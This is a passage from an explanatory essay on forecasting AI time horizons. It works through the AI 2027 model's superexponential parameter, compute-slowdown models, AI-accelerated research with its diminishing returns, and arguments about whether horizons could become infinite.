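With the AI 2027 values, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58), where *t* is in months. The exponent is negative because ln *r* is negative when *r* is below 1. The term in brackets falls steadily from 1 to zero at month 45, and because it is raised to a negative power, the horizon grows without limit as the term approaches zero. The horizon is about 5 working years at month 36, 240 at month 40 and 9 million at month 44, and it is infinite at month 45.

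When *r* is above 1, both signs change. For *r* = 1.1, the formula is 15 minutes × (1 + *t*/45)^7.27, which is a power of time. The horizon keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls and it never reaches infinity. Progress in this subexponential case is still rapid, with a forecast horizon of about 740 hours, or more than four working months, after 90 months.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

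The finite-time singularity follows from the sum of the costs. When *r* is below 1, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total cost of the doublings approaches

*T*₀ / (1 − *r*)

and never exceeds it, however many doublings there are. With 4.5 months and 0.9, the limit is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10, and the ten after that take less than 4. All the remaining doublings, of which there are infinitely many, fit into the last two months.

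The limit, *T*₀ / (1 − *r*), does not depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. These determine *n*, the number of doublings required, but any finite number of doublings takes less time than the limit. A forecaster who accepts the rule and the values of *T*₀ and *r* therefore accepts that any horizon, however long, will arrive within 45 months. When *r* is 0.9, the time left until the horizon becomes infinite is always ten times the current doubling time, because 1 / (1 − 0.9) is 10.

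Past the singularity, the formula gives complex numbers, because the term in brackets turns negative and is raised to a fractional power. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the answer had an imaginary part. As titotal accepts, a formula can be a good approximation over a limited period even if it breaks down later, and the AI 2027 simulation stops using this one once it reaches the threshold. However, many thresholds in the simulation lie close to the singularity, where the formula behaves most strangely. At Lifland's central threshold of ten working years, the doubling time has fallen from 4.5 months to about 25 days.

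### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested how much the starting horizon matters in the AI 2027 simulation by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, who reported the test, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon couldn't do anything useful, so one would expect the change to delay the forecast by a very long time.

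The formula accounts for most of this. The new start is 60 billion times shorter than the old one, which adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the time needed to reach one working month rises from 42 months to 203, or about 17 years. With *r* at 0.9, it rises from 28 months to just under its limit of 45. The superexponential runs therefore stayed early and the peak did not move, while the other runs moved much later and made the median later. The peak can come before month 45 because the simulation draws *T*₀ from a range. Its 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months puts the singularity 25 to 90 months after the start. The simulation also models AI speeding up AI research, which brings the dates forward further.

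Lifland replied in an appendix to the forecast that the probability of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon. He thinks the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at longer horizons, so anyone who starts the model from a far shorter horizon should also lower that probability. In May 2025 he updated the model to give each run a growing chance of becoming superexponential as its horizon lengthens, instead of deciding at the start whether the run is superexponential. Lifland and Jurkovic report that this change moved the median of the time-horizon method back by about five months.

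The reply is reasonable, and the test also needs care because it changed the starting horizon but kept the first doubling time at 4.5 months. On a single curve, the first doubling time depends on the starting horizon. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last all the way from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, and the latest one took 4.5 months, the first doubling would have taken about 15 years. The test therefore describes a world in which AI is almost useless and yet improves as fast as it did in 2025.

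The test still exposes a weakness. In the superexponential runs, the date depends mostly on *T*₀ and *r*, and very little on METR's measurement of what AI can currently do. When *r* is 0.9, the gap between current ability and the goal hardly affects the date, even though the forecast appears to work by dividing that gap by the rate of progress.

### Where the value of 0.9 came from

*r* was one of the less carefully chosen numbers in the AI 2027 model. Lifland recalled on AXRP that he set it to 0.9 because that seemed roughly reasonable. The original model used exactly 0.9 in every superexponential run, although it drew most other inputs from wide ranges. titotal criticized the forecast for giving no uncertainty for such an influential parameter. The May 2025 update added some uncertainty, which moved the median by only about a month.

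According to a graph caption in the *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling gets 15% easier (*r* = 0.85), but the simulation used 10% (*r* = 0.9). If *r* were 0.85, the singularity would come after 30 months instead of 45, and the one-month horizon after 23 months instead of 28. Lifland told titotal that the graph did not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it.

One way to judge a value of *r* is to compare how hard it makes two jumps in task length. Elsewhere in the AI 2027 material, titotal found an estimate that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. In working time, going from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings, and going from an hour to a week takes 5.3. If *r* is 0.9, the jump from a week to a year is about 60% as hard as the jump from an hour to a week, which is close to the estimate.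 For it to be exactly half as hard, *r* would have to be about 0.87.

The difference between 50% and 60% is surely too small for anyone to judge by intuition, but lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.87 brings the singularity forward from 45 months to 35. Nearer targets move less, with the one-month horizon arriving about three months earlier.

Lifland used comparisons like this more systematically for the AI Futures Model. He wrote down how hard he thought various jumps were relative to each other, without looking at what they implied for *r*, and then chose the value that best matched them. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. No value matched his judgements exactly, because a formula with one fixed ratio can't represent a belief that, say, doublings get easier only after a certain point.

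### Other curves that grow faster than an exponential

A constant *r* below 1 produces only one family of superexponential curves. Even if the doubling time is shrinking, it may not shrink by a fixed percentage with each doubling, and the horizon may never become infinite.

One alternative is a curve whose logarithm is a quadratic function of time:

log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*₀ + *at* + *bt*².

If *b* is positive, the number of doublings per month rises steadily but stays finite at every date, so there is no singularity. A curve of this kind, which titotal calls "quadexp", can look almost identical to the AI 2027 curve early on. For example, *a* and *b* can be chosen so that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second takes 4.05, as they do in the AI 2027 curve when *r* is 0.9. The quadratic curve then reaches a horizon of about five working years at month 45, when the AI 2027 curve reaches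 infinity.

Hyperbolic growth is more closely related to the AI 2027 curve. A plain hyperbola has the form *h*₀ / (1 − *t*/*t*\*), where *t*\* is the date of the singularity. The horizon doubles each time half of the remaining time to *t*\* passes, so *r* is 0.5. The AI 2027 curve is the same expression raised to the power 6.58, so it is also hyperbolic in the broad sense of the word. The plain hyperbola is much more extreme, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months it would reach infinity after 9 months.

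The trend could also be an exponential that switches to a faster rate. On a logarithmic axis, this is a straight line with a kink, after which the doubling time stays constant until something else changes. Lifland and Jurkovic cite doubling times of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and three and a half months from 2024 onward, and titotal suggests that a new training method may have moved AI onto a steeper line. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, raises a version of this idea in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project post that introduced the newer model. He asks whether forecasters should assume some chance each year that a new paradigm will change the slope.

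The table compares these curves. All of them start at 15 minutes and take 4.5 months to double the first time. The kinked line doubles every 4.5 months for its first four doublings, then every 3 months. The 3-month figure is only illustrative.

| Curve | Months to one working month | Months to ten working years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant *r* of 0.9 | 28 | 37 | month 45 |
| Quadratic logarithm | 31 | 47 | none |
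| Exponential with a switch | 34 | 55 | none |
| Plain exponential | 42 | 73 | none |

The first three curves all grow faster than the plain exponential, and they reach the one-month horizon within six months of each other. Their dates for the ten-year horizon differ by a year and a half. Knowing that growth is speeding up may be enough for a forecaster with a low threshold, but one with a high threshold also needs to know which curve the growth follows, and that is much harder to tell from a short record.

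### Which axis the parameter applies to

The months in these calculations are "2024-months", the AI 2027 simulation's unit of progress. One 2024-month is the amount of progress that AI made in a month at the 2024 rate. The simulation applies *r* to these units first, then converts them into dates, allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI progress as a whole, from compute and software together, runs at twice its 2024 pace, two 2024-months pass in each calendar month. The 45 months to the singularity are therefore 45 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and they could take more or less time on the calendar. Because of this conversion, runs in which *r* is 1, which the forecast labels exponential, can still bend upward when plotted against the date.

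The AI Futures Model applies *r* to effective compute and calls it the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It is the number of OOMs of effective compute that one doubling of the time horizon requires, divided by the number that the previous doubling required. If *c*₁ is the requirement for the first doubling, the requirement for the *k*th is

*c*ₖ = *c*₁ × *r*^(*k* − 1).

All the earlier formulas carry over, with OOMs of effective compute in place of months. Suppose the first doubling takes 0.48 OOMs, the figure that corresponds to software improving 6x a year. Ten doublings then take 3.1 OOMs if *r* is 0.9, 4.8 if it is 1, and 7.6 if it is 1.1. The trend with an *r* of 0.9 reaches infinity, its singularity, at 0.48 / 0.1 = 4.8 OOMs, the same point at which the exponential trend (*r* = 1) completes its tenth doubling.

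Progress measured in 2024-months can be converted to effective compute. If software growth was 6x, effective compute grew by 1.43 OOMs a year in 2024, so one 2024-month is about 0.12 OOMs. The AI 2027 model's first doubling of 4.5 months is then 0.54 OOMs, and its singularity is 5.4 OOMs from the start. The AI Futures Project can therefore describe this older model's curve as superexponential in effective compute too, even though its inputs were in months.

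The date of a singularity in effective compute depends on how quickly effective compute grows, and the singularity may never come. In the example with a first doubling of 0.48 OOMs and an *r* of 0.9, if effective compute stopped growing after 3 OOMs, a 15-minute horizon would rise to about 160 hours and stay there.

In the AI Futures Model, the central setting for the doubling difficulty growth factor is below 1, so the main forecast is superexponential in effective compute. Users of the online version can set the factor to 1 or higher. The factor doesn't include the effect of AI speeding up research, which the model includes in the growth of effective compute instead.

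A value of *r* estimated from METR's graph can't go straight into the AI Futures Model, because the graph uses release dates and the model's *r* is defined in terms of effective compute. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon needs 10% fewer OOMs of effective compute than the last, but effective compute also grows 10% more slowly during each doubling than during the one before. The two changes cancel, so every doubling takes the same amount of calendar time, and METR's graph shows a straight line even though *r* in the model is 0.9.

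## From effective compute to calendar dates

A forecast in effective compute gives a date only after the forecaster decides how fast effective compute will grow. Let *g* be the number of OOMs of effective compute that developers add in a year, and *c* the number of OOMs that the next doubling of the time horizon requires. The next doubling then takes

12 × *c* / *g* months.

Even when *r* is 1 and *c* never changes, the doublings take equal amounts of calendar time only if *g* stays constant too.

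Suppose *c* is 0.48 and *g* starts at 1.43, so a doubling takes about four months. If *g* stays there, five years add 7.2 OOMs, enough for 15 doublings. If *g* falls steadily by 0.2 a year, the same five years add 4.7 OOMs and fewer than 10 doublings. If it rises at that rate, they add 9.7 OOMs and 20 doublings. On a graph of the horizon against effective compute, all three paths lie on one straight line. On METR's graph, the path would bend downward if *g* fell and upward if it rose.

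Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They also thought AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon.

### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's trend. Their model has two equations. *C* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency, as before, and *X* is the compute that a company spends on experiments:

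*h* = *F*(*S* × *C*)

d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^(1 − *β*) × *X*^*λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon *h* depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function *F*. The second equation is a standard one from the economics of growth. Software improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, but it gets harder to improve as it gets better. The parameters *λ* and *β* set the strength of these two effects, respectively, and *k* is a constant.

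The second equation does not include researchers, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck and that extra labour, human or AI, would not help. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. They accept that the model would stop applying if one began.

Dividing the second equation by *S* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, *k* × *S*^(−*β*) × *X*^*λ*. If *S* grows too fast for *X* to keep up, this rate falls, and if *S* grows too slowly, the rate rises. It settles where the two effects balance:

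growth rate of *S* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *X*.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap from this balance closes within months, because compute is growing so quickly. Software progress is then a fixed multiple of the growth in experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate *G*, effective compute grows at (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *G*, and the horizon grows at

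*ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *G*.

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the software stays the same. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so *ε* must have been roughly constant too. This requires *F* to be a power law, so each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of OOMs of effective compute (*r* = 1). If *F* keeps this form, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, whatever the values of *λ* and *β*.

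To check whether *ε* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same training methods. They had 30 data points over about four OOMs of training compute. Using the same slope for every family and benchmark explained 91% of the variation that compute could account for, and 95% after they corrected for Meta training its larger Llama models on no more text than its small ones. They estimated *ε* at 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes 0.30 / 0.454, or about 0.66 OOMs. The points level off a little at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the evidence as decisive.

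This check tests only *F*. It can't show whether software progress would slow if growth in experiment compute slowed. The historical record can't show this either, because both grew steadily over the same years. The model's strongest prediction therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested against a real slowdown.

### OpenAI's compute projection

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues needed estimates of past and future compute. They estimated what OpenAI spent on research and training from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted the dollars into FLOP. For later years, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection,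 compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

The forecast itself is a single line of arithmetic:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

In a scenario that Whitfill and colleagues describe as mainly illustrative, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives 7 years later than under the simple trend.

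The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter today and has more doublings left when the slowdown begins. If a target needs *n* doublings and *m* are complete when the doubling time rises from *d*₁ to *d*₂, the delay is (*n* − *m*) × (*d*₂ − *d*₁). Suppose doublings take 7 months for the first three years and 14 months after that. If the 50% horizon is 7 doublings from a target, it reaches the target 13 months late. An 80% horizon about five times shorter needs 2.3 more doublings and reaches the same target 29 months late. A slowdown in compute therefore causes the longest delays for high thresholds, such as Lifland's ten working years.

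The delays also depend on *r*. When Whitfill and colleagues let *ε* fall as compute grew, to match the slight levelling off in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from 2 years to 7. A falling *ε* means that each doubling takes more effective compute than the last, so more of the growth in the horizon happens after the slowdown. If doublings instead get easier, as the AI Futures Project believes, the 7-year figure for the one-month horizon is an upper bound.

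### If software progress doesn't depend on compute

The second equation matters enough to compare with the opposite assumption, that software improves at a steady pace whatever happens to compute. Suppose compute grows 4.5x a year, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and compute growth then drops to 1.5x a year. If software growth stays at 3x, effective compute growth falls from 13.5x to 4.5x a year. That is a fall from 1.13 to 0.65 OOMs a year, so the doubling time rises to 4 × 1.13 / 0.65, or 6.9 months. If software growth stays at 60x, effective compute growth falls only from 270x to 90x a year, and the doubling time rises to 5.0 months.

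Whitfill and colleagues give an intermediate case in an appendix, where they add research staff to the second equation. They use values estimated for OpenAI, where labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research and staff numbers grow 1.6x a year. They calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The table applies the same values to the larger slowdown in the example, with staff growth unchanged.

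| What drives software progress | Software growth before | Software growth after | Doubling time after | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff | 60x | 60x | 5.0 months | 50 months |
| Neither compute nor staff | 16x | 16x | 5.4 months | 54 months |
| Neither compute nor staff | 6x | 6x | 6.0 months | 60 months |
| Neither compute nor staff | 3x | 3x | 6.9 months | 69 months |
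| Compute and staff | 2.2x | 1.5x | 10.9 months | 109 months |
| Compute alone | 3x | 1.3x | 14.8 months | 148 months |

Without the slowdown, ten doublings would take 40 months in every row. The last row gives the same doubling time for any initial rate of software growth, because software and hardware slow in the same proportion. In the first four rows, the doubling time depends heavily on that initial rate. A forecaster who attributes most past progress to software can expect a hardware slowdown to cause less delay, provided that the software progress was independent of hardware.

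Software progress probably wasn't fully independent of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest software gains grow with scale. Experiments also use a lot of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training uses only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. But a model in which staff contribute nothing is hard to believe, and it rules out any help from AI systems that do research. Something like the row with both compute and staff seems the most reasonable of these for a world in which AI does little of the research.

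The AI 2027 model allowed for slower inputs more crudely. In the method that starts from RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic halved the rate of compute scaling from 2029 on, because they doubted that spending could keep growing as fast. They also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly if no superhuman coder had arrived by about 2028. To represent this, they took the geometric mean of two rules, one that halves the pace of research and one that subtracts half of the 2024 human pace. If AI had already doubled the pace from 1 to 2, the rules would give 1 and 1.5, for a mean of 1.22.

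### AI that speeds up AI research

AI assistance pushes *g* the other way. The AI 2027 model represents it with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with humans alone. For a superhuman coder, Jurkovic's central estimate of the multiplier was 5.5 (80% range 2 to 20) and Lifland's was 8.5 (80% range 2.5 to 40). For the present-day multiplier, the model used about 1.1, based on Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

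The simulation has to fill in the values between today and the superhuman coder. It first calculates *P*, the total progress required, in months at the 2024 rate. After *p* months of that progress, the published code set the uplift *u* to

*u*(*p*) = *u*₀ × (*u*_SC / *u*₀)^(*p*/*P*),

where *u*₀ is today's uplift and *u*_SC is the uplift from a superhuman coder. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. With Lifland's values, uplift starts at 1.1, reaches 3.06 at the halfway point and ends at 8.5.

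Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and compute for the other half. AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, so the overall speed is (1 + *u*) / 2, which is 1.05 at the start, 2.03 halfway and 4.75 at the end. The simulation moves forward one day at a time, adds that day's progress, recalculates the speed, and stops when the total reaches *P*.

The rising speed makes even the "exponential" runs, where *r* is 1, superexponential in calendar time. A doubling that would take 4.5 months at the 2024 rate takes 4.3 months at the start, 2.2 months halfway and less than one month at the end. In these runs, reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold takes about 38 months, compared with 73 at a constant speed. The runs with *r* at 0.9 are superexponential both because each doubling needs less progress than the last and because progress speeds up.

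titotal objected to the label "exponential" for this reason. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note to their forecast that the labels apply before the model takes account of AI automating research.

### Running the simulation backwards

An interpolation formula like this also gives values for the past, since *p* can be negative. titotal ran Jurkovic's version backwards and found a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022, compared with about 1.1 at the start of the forecast. The model therefore implied that AI had made research about 80% faster in three years, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. (titotal puts the implied speedup at 66%, which is the rise from 0.6 to 1.)

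A value below 1 is possible because the model measures speed relative to 2024. The problem is the ratio between the two dates, because the formula could not match both the forecasters' view of the past and their view of the future. titotal calculated that if uplift had been 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the same formula would give a superhuman coder an uplift of only 1.17, which is almost no acceleration.

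The AI Futures Project accepted this criticism and traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speedup itself, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1:

*u*(*p*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × ((*u*_SC − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))^(*p*/*P*).

In this version, the speedup grows from 10% to 750% by equal ratios. Halfway there, uplift is 1.87 instead of 3.06. Going backwards, the speedup shrinks towards zero, so uplift never falls below 1. Lifland based this form on an intuition that going from a 5% speedup to 10% is about as hard as going from 50% to 100%.

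With the corrected formula, the 73 months of progress in the example take 47.7 calendar months instead of 38.4. The difference of about nine months agrees with the effect on the median that Lifland and Jurkovic report in a December 2025 note on the bug.

To test the correction, the group collected six people's estimates of the research speedup from earlier AI systems and found that the new curve was reasonably close to them. All six people, including Lifland, Jurkovic and Kokotajlo, had ties to the project, and their estimates were guesses. The correction makes the model consistent with its makers' beliefs about the past, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that those beliefs are right. The path from 1.1 to 8.5 still depends on Lifland's intuition about equal ratios.

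The group also found a smaller mistake in the starting value. The 1.1 for early 2025 is relative to research without AI, but the model's unit of progress was a month in 2024, when AI already helped somewhat. The group estimated uplift at 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024, so the increase since then was well below 10%.

### Diminishing returns to research

Correcting the interpolation did not solve a deeper problem in the original AI 2027 model. Under its assumptions, if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Software that had improved 6x a year would improve 36x a year.

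Lifland replaced this assumption in the May 2025 update, and the AI Futures Model develops the replacement further. Let *R* be research effort. Software efficiency follows

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*,

which has the same form as the second equation of Whitfill and colleagues, with research effort in place of experiment compute. Rearranging and adding up over time gives

*S*^*β* = *β* × (all research effort so far).

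Each doubling of accumulated effort therefore multiplies software efficiency by the same factor, 2^(1/*β*). To keep software improving at a constant percentage rate, research effort has to keep growing.

Suppose research effort doubles every year without AI, and AI then adds a single overnight doubling. Software improves twice as fast at first. As the easier discoveries run out, growth falls back towards its old rate, and software ends up one year ahead of where it would have been. The lead is one year whatever the value of *β*, because the overnight doubling raises effort by as much as a year of normal growth. In the old model, the lead would keep growing indefinitely.

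Under the new equation, AI can still bend the trend upward for a long time, but only if its uplift keeps rising. The AI Futures Project says in a note on its method that leaving out diminishing returns was an error it had not realised it was making.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

The AI Futures Model also calculates research effort in several steps, because experiments need coders to write them and compute to run them. Faster coding is of limited use to a company whose chips are already busy.

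Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI can't do yet hold up the rest. The model then reduces the total to its square root, because many coders working in parallel get in each other's way. Next, it combines coding with experiment compute:

experiments = [*a* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

*K* is experiment compute adjusted for diminishing returns, *L* is the square root of coding labour, and *a* is the weight on compute. The central value of *ρ* is −0.155, and a negative *ρ* means each input limits what the other can achieve. The model then multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

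The table applies the steps to different levels of automation. The calculations assume that compute and taste stay fixed, AI does the automated tasks at no cost, the human coders move to the remaining tasks, and compute and coding have equal weight. These simplifications are meant to show the mechanism, and the numbers are not outputs of the model.

| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After the square root | Experiments |
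|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 90% | 32x | 5.6x | 2.2x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x | 4.5x |

Automating half of all coding increases the number of experiments by less than a third. A thousandfold increase in coding labour multiplies it by only 4.5, and unlimited coding labour would multiply it by just under 90. In the original AI 2027 code, uplift had already reached 3.06 by the halfway point. This difference is a large part of why the newer model produces less acceleration before coding is fully automated.

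The ceiling is very uncertain. The AI Futures Model's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2x to about 200x. A forecaster whose estimate is near the bottom of that range would expect AI coders to change *g* very little, whatever the coders' time horizon. The bottleneck is also less certain than the formula implies, since AI researchers with plenty of labour might learn more from each experiment or turn to research that needs less compute.

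Including experiment compute links the two forces that act on *g*. In the AI Futures Model, a hardware slowdown reduces the compute available for training, experiments and running AI coders. Software progress then slows too, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, but AI labour can make up some of the loss.

Whether AI could keep *g* rising without more hardware depends on whether better AI increases research effort fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also centres on this comparison. If research effort grows in proportion to *S*^*m*, the growth rate of software is proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*). It rises over time if *m* is greater than *β* and falls towards zero if *m* is smaller. When *m* is greater, effective compute itself follows a curve towards infinity, at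 least until it meets physical limits. The time horizon could then grow faster and faster over calendar time, even if every doubling took exactly as much effective compute as the last.

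## Arguments that each doubling gets easier or harder

AI that speeds up research can reduce the calendar time each doubling takes, but it can't explain a value of *r* below 1 in the AI Futures Model. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether there is any reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth even without much automation of AI research. The recent speed-up in measured horizons is too brief to settle the question, so forecasters have mostly reasoned about what long tasks require.

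### The argument from an infinite horizon

Lifland expects that an AI will eventually be very likely to finish almost any task faster than the best person in the world. He argued on AXRP that it would succeed nearly every time at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, because no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve is finite at every point, so if developers build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially with effective compute. METR's researchers made a similar point in the paper that introduced time horizons.

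The conclusion follows if the assumptions are true, but one of them is that the present trend leads to such an AI at all. According to *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the trend can't reach superintelligence without bending, that could mean either that it will bend or that developers won't reach superintelligence on their current trajectory. The post favours the second reading, but allows that developers may switch trajectories.

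A forecaster can also count the same belief twice. Suppose a forecaster expects superhuman AI by 2035 for reasons unrelated to time horizons, and infers that the time-horizon trend must bend upward. Because the bend was inferred from the 2035 date, it can't also be a reason to move that date earlier.

An AI could beat people at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon under METR's scoring, contrary to another assumption. The AI 2027 forecast conceded this in a passage that titotal quotes. METR grades an AI on how many tasks it completes, whether or not a person would have done better. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still complete fewer than half the tasks at some length.

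Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagined a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour, and an AI that succeeds at 30% of these tasks. METR takes the length of a task from the people who succeed, so it would put the AI's horizon below one hour, even though the AI is far more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen person. Lifland prefers to define a task's length as the time a typical worker would need, assuming the worker always finishes eventually, if only by trying every possible strategy. He also counts an AI's success only if the AI is at least as efficient as a person. An infinite horizon makes more sense under Lifland's definition, but METR's data points aren't based on that definition.

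METR's logistic formula shows what an infinite horizon would require. The formula sets the logarithm of the odds of success at *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*). For a one-minute task, log₂ *t* is zero, so this is just *β* log₂ *h*, with *h* in minutes. If *a* stands for that value, then

log₂ *h* = *a* / *β*.

An AI can raise *a* by getting better at tasks of all lengths, or lower *β* by losing less of its reliability as tasks get longer. If each OOM of effective compute raises *a* by the same amount and doesn't change *β*, the horizon grows exponentially. If each OOM instead lowers *β* by the same amount, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite when *β* reaches zero. In the table, success on one-minute tasks stays at 98% and only *β* changes, starting from METR's average of 0.6.

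| Slope *β* | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 hours |
| 0.3 | 240 hours |
| 0.2 | 14 working years |
| 0.1 | 25 million working years |
| 0 | infinite |

Lifland said on AXRP that the slope should eventually flatten if his theory is right, but that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

Chess helps explain why people disagree about whether infinity is a sensible endpoint. Suppose researchers had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need to think about each move to beat them. That time would have risen for years, then jumped to infinity once no amount of thinking was enough. Ordinary chess ratings show no such jump, and programs kept improving steadily after they passed the best players. A horizon measured in human time could likewise become infinite without anything unusual happening to the AI.

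Human time is also a doubtful unit for very long tasks. titotal imagines a task that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with internet access but no help from anyone else. titotal first thought that an AI able to do this would be superintelligent, then withdrew the claim because some existing software took a thousand person-years to write. But teams wrote that software, and their work is not equivalent to one person working for a thousand years. METR's method would also need someone who had finished the task. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, so the method would count it as a seven-year task, even though other mathematicians had failed for centuries.

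Even if all the assumptions hold, they don't determine where the curve bends. For example, two curves can both start at 15 minutes, need 0.48 OOMs for the first doubling and eventually reach infinity. In one, *r* is 0.9 from the start. The other is exponential up to ten working years, then switches to an *r* of 0.9. The first reaches ten working years after 3.9 OOMs and the second after 7.8. At 1.43 OOMs a year, the first takes less than three years and the second takes five and a half.

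The AI 2027 forecast acknowledged that an infinite endpoint might be weak evidence about the curve's shape over the range the forecast covered. Lifland answers that the curve probably won't stay exponential until the last moment and then turn vertical, so some of the bend should appear earlier. That is plausible, but the bend could still begin beyond any threshold that matters for automating coding. When Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite point in 2045, Lifland said relying on intuition was unavoidable for now.

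### Kokotajlo's toy model

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show how a horizon could become infinite. A reader restated it in an exchange with him on the AI Futures Project's blog. In the model, performance on a project rises in a straight line with the time spent on it, for both a person and an AI:

human performance = *a*_H + *b*_H × *t*

AI performance = *a*_A + *b*_A × *t*

The AI starts ahead (*a*_A is larger than *a*_H) but gains less from each extra hour (*b*_A is smaller than *b*_H). The person therefore catches up at

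*t*\* = (*a*_A − *a*_H) / (*b*_H − *b*_A).

This crossing point is the AI's time horizon, since the AI does better than the person on shorter projects and worse on longer ones. In the table, the AI starts one unit of performance ahead, and the person gains one unit an hour.

| AI's gain per hour | Improvement since the last row | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 2 hours |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 hours |
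| 0.875 | 0.125 | 8 hours |
| 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 16 hours |
| 1 | 0.0625 | infinite |

Each doubling takes half as much improvement as the last. If every order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same amount to the AI's hourly gain, *r* is 0.5 and the curve is a plain hyperbola.

However, this result depends on the AI's hourly gain catching up with the person's. If each OOM instead closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, the AI's rate approaches the person's without reaching it, and the horizon grows exponentially. If the hourly gains stay the same and only the AI's head start grows, by an equal amount with each OOM, the horizon also rises by equal amounts, which is subexponential. The toy model clearly explains how superexponential growth could happen, but it can't show that it will.

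The reader objected that returns to time are not linear. Studies of inference compute generally find that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of compute and then levels off. People's returns flatten too, and the reader thought that even Einstein would eventually have reached a limit if he had a hundred years to work. Kokotajlo agreed that both lines should bend downward and level off, but said that an interactive version of the model has settings for curved lines, which lead to the same qualitative conclusions.

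A quick calculation supports him. If performance rises with the natural logarithm of hours instead of with hours, the same head start and gaps in the rate of gain give horizons of about 7, 55 and 3,000 hours in the first three rows, so the horizon grows even faster. Ceilings don't change the conclusion either, because the two curves never cross once the AI's is above the person's at every length.

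The same reader, a physicist, argued that an infinite horizon would be like infinite energy, since moving ever more blocks takes ever more work. But an AI that moves each block faster than a person will finish first however many blocks there are, and no single job has to be infinite. The reader also objected that METR gives AI systems a fixed computing budget for each problem and doesn't measure how their performance improves with extra time. This objection is harder to answer, and it means METR's horizons can't show whether the AI's rate of gain is approaching the human rate.

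### Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

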